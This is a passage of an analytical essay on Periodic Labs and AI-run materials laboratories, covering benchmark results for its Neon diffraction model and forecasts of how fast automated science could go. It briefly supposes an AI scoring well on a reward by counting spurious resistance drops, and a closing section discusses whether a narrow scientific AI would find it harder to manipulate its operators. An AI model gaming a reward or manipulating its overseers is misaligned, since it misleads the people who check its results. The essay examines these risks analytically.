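The problem gets worse when real discoveries are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts produce a new compound, and the software correctly identifies all 20 but also counts 5% of the 980 failures as successes. It would report 69 successes, 49 of them false.

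A critical temperature is harder to misread, but mistakes are still possible. In some samples of LK-99, the supposed room-temperature superconductor of 2023, resistance dropped sharply at around 100 °C. The likely cause was an impurity, copper sulphide, whose crystal structure changes near that temperature. An AI rewarded for any steep drop in resistance would have scored highly with those samples. Periodic can guard against this by requiring zero resistance and checking that the sample expels a magnetic field, as superconductors do. Even then, a thin network of some known superconductor in the powder could be carrying the current, so the company would need X-ray diffraction to find out which compound was superconducting.

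Disorder has also caused confusion outside autonomous laboratories. In 2025 Microsoft's MatterGen team reported that partners had made TaCr₂O₆, a compound its model had designed. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued later that year that it was really a disordered compound first reported in 1972 and included in the model's training data.

### Laboratories that measured performance directly

Automated searches look stronger when they optimize for how well a material works. Ju Li's group at MIT built CRESt, a system that combines language models with laboratory robots, and used it to look for fuel-cell catalysts. The group reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the system explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in about three months. It found an eight-element catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

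The power output of a working cell is a good reward, because the catalyst is useful even if nobody knows exactly how its atoms are arranged. CRESt therefore supports Cubuk's view of physical rewards better than the A-Lab does. But its search was also easier than Periodic's. The MIT group was improving the mixture of metals in a type of catalyst that already worked, so most attempts gave some useful signal. Periodic is looking for superconductors, and most compounds don't superconduct at any temperature that a laboratory would normally test.

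The closest precedent for Periodic is *Closed-loop superconducting materials discovery* (2023) by Pogue and colleagues, a team led from Johns Hopkins University. Their model predicted which compounds might superconduct. The researchers made and measured some of them, then added the results, including the failures, to the model's training data. Over four rounds, this feedback more than doubled the success rate. The team found one new superconductor, made of zirconium, indium and nickel, and rediscovered five that were missing from the training data.

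This result supports the founders' central claim more directly than GNoME or the A-Lab does, since measurements on real samples made the model better at finding superconductors. However, people did the laboratory work, and none of the compounds came close to the record critical temperature. The study also didn't need a large language model, so it provides little evidence about whether one would do better.

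### Periodic Neon

Periodic Neon, which the company announced in September 2026, addresses the step that went wrong at the A-Lab, which was identifying the crystals in a sample. According to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), a complicated sample can take an expert several hours, because peaks from different crystals overlap and the expert has to consult databases, energy calculations and the literature.

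Neon has about one trillion parameters and is built on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Periodic mid-trained it on scientific papers, code and its own experimental data, then used reinforcement learning on data from its laboratory. Periodic also built a harness, software that gives the model the experiment's details, materials databases and diffraction tools. A single analysis can run for more than an hour as the model moves between them.

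The company tested Neon on FrontierXRD, a benchmark of 134 difficult samples from real experiments. The complex samples with an accepted answer contain about five different crystals on average. Neon solved 55.3% of the samples, and the original Kimi K2.6 solved 2.7%. 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 40% and that GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon, but it doesn't give Astra's exact score. Neon cost a little over $4 per problem at its highest setting, compared with more than $7 for Astra.

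Every model in the comparison used Periodic's harness, so Neon's lead doesn't come from better tools. At a similar cost per problem, though, the harness succeeded 3.8 times as often as a set-up built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with standard diffraction software. A laboratory that gave a general model equally good tools might get much of the benefit without training its own model.

With 134 samples, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The improvement over Kimi K2.6 is far too large to be chance, and the lead over Claude Fable 5.1 probably is too. The lead over Astra is harder to judge without its score.

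Periodic also checked whether Neon had memorised the chemistry in its training data. It prepared 198 more samples from chemical systems kept out of training, and Neon again beat the other models. The company described this set as easier than FrontierXRD, according to 网易, but the result is still evidence that Neon learned something general about reading diffraction patterns.

Neon is the best support so far for the founders' view that experimental data can give a small company an advantage. Earlier neural networks for this task learned mostly from simulated patterns, because researchers had few large collections of measured ones, and the networks often did worse on real samples. Periodic's laboratory now produces measured patterns around the clock. It isn't clear from the published scores how much of the gain came from these patterns, because Neon also learned from papers and code. Periodic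 could find out by training a second version without the laboratory data and comparing the two.

Training peaked at about 1,300 Nvidia H200 chips, which NetEase contrasts with the more than 100,000 newer chips behind Astra. The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because Moonshot had already paid to train Kimi K2.6, and Astra is a general model that does far more than read diffraction patterns. The figures suggest that a company can specialise an existing model quite cheaply.

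An accuracy of 55% on hard samples is still low for use as a reward. Periodic chose these samples because experts find them difficult, so Neon presumably does better on ordinary ones, and the company can send doubtful cases to a person. A single success rate also doesn't separate minor errors from serious ones. Missing a minor impurity does little harm, but mistaking a disordered known compound for a new ordered one repeats the A-Lab's problem. The success rate also depends on how Periodic settled the accepted answers, since experts who relied on the same X-ray patterns could have made the same mistake as the model.

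Other groups are also working on the problem. *Dara* (2025) presents software that tests several explanations of each pattern, which should make it less likely to accept the first crystal that fits. *AutoXRD* (2026) describes language-model agents for analysing powder patterns and a way to evaluate them. Running Neon and these systems on the same public set of measured patterns, including some from disordered compounds, would be a much better test than FrontierXRD alone.

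In October 2025, according to DeepTech深科技, Cubuk said that Periodic's laboratory was built but its robots were not yet fully working. Less than a year later it was running 24 hours a day on possible superconductors and magnets, with Neon analysing the results. The company is now training the model to plan experiments, design recipes and choose what to try next.

Periodic's September announcements covered a model, computing infrastructure and a laboratory, but no new superconductor or magnet.

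## What the company's premise implies for forecasts of automated science

If an AI system has to run experiments to discover anything, slow furnaces and instruments limit how much it can speed up science. Forecasters disagree about how tight that limit is, and several restated their positions in November 2026.

### Experiments set the pace

When Fedus said that a coding model wouldn't cure cancer, he was talking about models that speed up their own development. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, he calls such self-improvement promising for software, where data is plentiful and tests are quick, but he doesn't expect it to spread to fields where nobody has yet done the necessary experiments.

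Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more optimistic account of the same limit in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked how much extra intelligence helps when progress is also limited by other factors, and named five. Cells, animals and chemical reactions work at their own speed. Some data doesn't exist yet, as in particle physics, where theorists have to wait for bigger accelerators. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow people down, and physics makes some things impossible.

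Amodei still expected AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up, partly because he thought many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He also expected AI to find ways around some limits, for instance by designing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

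His later essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, again defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He has said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology has advanced about as fast as he expected. A commenter on the forum page *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that these limits can't be bypassed.

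### AI research first, then the physical world

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, expects AI to take over AI research before it transforms other fields. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

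Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

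The forecast is about white-collar work, which doesn't include physical tasks such as loading a furnace, so it needs a further step before it applies to materials science. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, supplied part of that step in Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all the research on AI. The resulting systems would learn quickly from any kind of experience, so they might need far fewer samples than Periodic's models do. In *AI 2027*, superhuman AIs direct the construction of robots and factories in special economic zones with few regulations.

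In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, discusses the objection that the whole change could take decades. Scarce computing power may slow AI research, and construction times and regulations may slow automation. The scenario's answer to the first point is that smarter researchers use computers more efficiently. About half of AI's recent progress came from better methods, so making that half ten times faster would make overall progress about five times faster with the same computers. This argument is weaker for factories than for AI research, because factories take time to build even with excellent plans.

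Epoch AI argued in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult each technology is to develop. It knew of only one public attempt to assess that difficulty with explicit assumptions about future AI. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system and calculated that, with abundant robot labour, it could double in size within weeks. His calculation covers producing something people already know how to make, not discovering something unknown, such as a compound that superconducts at room temperature.

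Some people who take rapid AI progress seriously expect it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and treated the date when AI gains an ability separately from the date when it changes the physical world. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo, gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone would set off runaway progress within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Mixing powders takes less dexterity than folding laundry, so clumsy robots are unlikely to limit Periodic for long.

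### Institutions slow everything down

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more than progress in AI. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to work on reducing such delays by asking what prevents more testing by simulation and how regulators could work differently.

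Kapoor and colleagues associate AI chief executives with the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, and cite Amodei's forecast of a century's progress in a few years as an example. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay included human constraints among its limits. They and Amodei disagree mainly about how much those constraints will slow progress.

New materials face delays of this kind too. Physicists discovered YBCO's superconductivity in 1987, but companies took nearly two decades to start selling long lengths of wire made with it, partly because the material is a brittle ceramic. Even a room-temperature superconductor might need years of development before it carried current in a power grid.

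Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *Could AI slow science?*, pointed out that the annual number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They fear that AI will widen this gap by producing more papers without more understanding. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum summary of the essay, lists AI tools that look for errors among the remedies. The A-Lab's disputed compounds illustrate the problem, because outside chemists took far longer to check the results than the robots took to produce them.

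### How much time could AI save?

These forecasts differ most over how far better thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a materials project takes 100 days, with 20 spent on thinking and 80 on experiments that must run one after another. The table adds one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Days of thought | Days of experiments | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Thought becomes instant | 0 | 80 | 1.25 times |
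| The project also needs half as many experiments | 0 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Each experiment also becomes ten times quicker | 0 | 4 | 25 times |

Even an infinitely fast thinker saves only a fifth of the time if it needs the same experiments as a person. Once thought is instant, the speed-up is

1 / (0.8 × n / q)

where n is the fraction of the original experiments that the project still needs and q is how many times quicker each one runs. A tenfold speed-up like the one Amodei forecast for biology would therefore require n/q to fall to one eighth. An AI could achieve that by needing an eighth as many experiments, or by needing half as many and running each one four times faster.

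Fedus thinks n won't fall much until models have learned from many real experiments. Kokotajlo expects much better AI to reduce n and raise q fairly soon. The formula doesn't cover the concern raised by Kapoor and colleagues. If the project's result needs another 100 days of testing and approval, the best case in the table cuts the total from 200 days to 104, making the whole process less than twice as fast.

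More furnaces don't speed up a series of experiments in which each recipe depends on the previous result. Suppose the 80 days consist of 40 such experiments that take two days each. A laboratory with 40 furnaces would still need 80 days, because it could usefully run only one furnace at a time. If the recipes were independent, it could finish in two days. The A-Lab managed about 21 recipes a day partly because it was working on 58 separate targets.

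If a result leaves ten plausible next experiments, a laboratory with spare furnaces could run all ten at once and skip a step. But looking three steps ahead this way takes more than 1,000 furnaces, and it works only if someone can list the options in advance. Parallel experiments are more useful for simple questions. With ten furnaces at different temperatures, a laboratory can find roughly the right temperature in one round, whereas it might need several rounds with a single furnace.

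Making each experiment ten times quicker is harder still. Robots remove delays between steps, such as a finished sample waiting overnight for someone to unload it. But atoms have to move through solid grains for powders to react, and slow reactions explained most of the A-Lab's failures. A clever planner could sometimes help by choosing finer powders or different ingredients.

### What thinking has achieved without a laboratory

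In 2026 AI made rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI ran more than ten thousand agents for about 88 hours and obtained a proof related to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If all those agents worked throughout, they did about a century of work in under four days. A laboratory could not compress a chain of dependent experiments in the same way by adding furnaces, because each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before it.

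AI has also progressed quickly in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gives AI agents realistic, unpublished research problems and the tools a physicist would normally use, and grades only the final answers. It keeps problems that agents can already solve. The benchmark resembles First Proof, a mathematics challenge, except that people assess the proofs in First Proof. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers and found that the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

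Results are more mixed when a problem departs from published work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, changed the assumptions behind existing theories and asked five models to work out the consequences. The models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems without outside sources. Tools helped four of the five models solve more, but conceptual errors persisted.

This suggests that the 20 days of thought in the example could soon shrink to almost nothing, at least for well-defined calculations. It is weaker evidence that the 80 days of experiments will shrink. A well-tested theory can replace much laboratory work, as it did for some high-pressure superconductors, but physicists have long lacked an agreed theory of copper-based superconductors. An AI that calculated perfectly from the wrong theory could still suggest useless compounds. If AI found the right theory, it might eliminate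 more experiments than any improvement in laboratory planning would.

### Choosing fewer experiments

More direct evidence comes from AI research, where the experiments run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended research problems to test how well 20 models and 24 human experts designed successive experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A model received a multiplier of two if it matched the best expert attempt with half as much computation, counted along the chain of experiments.

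If a model with a multiplier of two kept all of that skill in the materials project, the 80 days of experiments would fall to 40. If thinking also took no time, the project would run 2.5 times faster, as in the table. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. At the same rate, it would grow 16-fold in another year, though the uncertainty range runs from about 5-fold to 130-fold.

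The transfer to materials is doubtful, however. A model can learn a great deal about AI research from papers and code, and a computer experiment is usually much easier to repeat exactly than a furnace run. The missing cooling rates and impure powders that bother Fedus have few equivalents in software. A project also needs at least one experiment, and a new superconductor would need several just to rule out errors.

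Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models a fixed problem, so their test did not cover choosing what to study. Kapoor and colleagues report that when AI agents did open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. An AI might therefore be very good at choosing the next furnace temperature and still need a person to decide which family of compounds to investigate.

Periodic's own experience complicates Fedus's case. 机器之心 described a backlog of data at the company's first small laboratory, which meant that interpretation held the team back more than the furnaces did. If a laboratory made 21 samples a day, as the A-Lab did, and an expert needed three hours to interpret each one, it would need about eight full-time experts to keep up. If interpretation and planning took up 80 of a project's 100 days in such a laboratory, instant thought would make the project five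 times faster with the same furnaces.

This means that experiments are not always the slowest part of research. It is still consistent with the claim that AI needs experiments, since there would have been nothing to interpret without the laboratory. Periodic Neon now does some of the interpretation, and as it improves, the furnaces may become the main limit again.

### More laboratories

Investors are funding a large increase in experimental capacity. Lila Sciences and Radical AI have together raised about $600 million, and Contrary Research reports that Lila's October 2025 round valued it at more than $1.3 billion.

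Warp Sciences joined them in October 2026 with $215 million at a valuation of $865 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*. Once drug researchers find a promising molecule, they often make hundreds or thousands of variants to improve it, and they have long sent this work to Chinese contractors. Warp wants to do it in an automated American laboratory. Its founder, Weil, gives nearly the same reason as Fedus for building one. He says AI has changed chemistry less than software or mathematics because chemistry depends more on experiments, and "the models need to see that data". Warp's chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves to record what they do. Periodic's scientists didn't enjoy wearing cameras, so Warp's chemists may need persuading.

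Including Periodic's seed round, these companies have raised about $1.1 billion. That is a lot for young companies but less than a tenth of one percent of what businesses worldwide spend on research and development each year. The funding is good evidence that more automated experiments are coming, but much weaker evidence that they will produce discoveries faster, especially where each experiment has to wait for the previous one.

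### Would a specialised scientific AI be safer?

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, introduced the launch interview with a safety argument for this kind of company. He suggested that the safest route in the long run might be to build superintelligent systems that each cover a single field. An AI that advances physics does not need to be exceptionally good at persuading people or modelling what they think, and without those skills it would have more trouble manipulating its operators.

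Periodic is a poor example of this idea because it starts from general language models. Neon was built on Kimi K2.6, which had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and mid-training on crystals doesn't reliably remove what a model knows about people. GNoME, which had no language model, came much closer to what Labenz describes. But it couldn't read a paper, write a simulation or explain a result to an engineer, and Periodic wants to sell a system that does all three.

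Specialisation also gives little protection against misuse. A model trained only on materials science could still help design a weapon, and Fedus names defence among the industries that Periodic wants to serve. The danger depends heavily on what a laboratory can make. Heating oxides in a furnace is probably less worrying than making thousands of variants of biologically active molecules, which Warp intends to do. However, Periodic's plans also include chemistry more broadly.

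Labenz noted that his safety argument did not come up in the interview. The risk section of Contrary Research's profile covers slow discoveries, weak transfer between fields and competition, but not misuse. Customers and outsiders would learn more from a published policy on which materials Periodic will refuse to make, who can override a refusal, and how much the AI may do without human approval.
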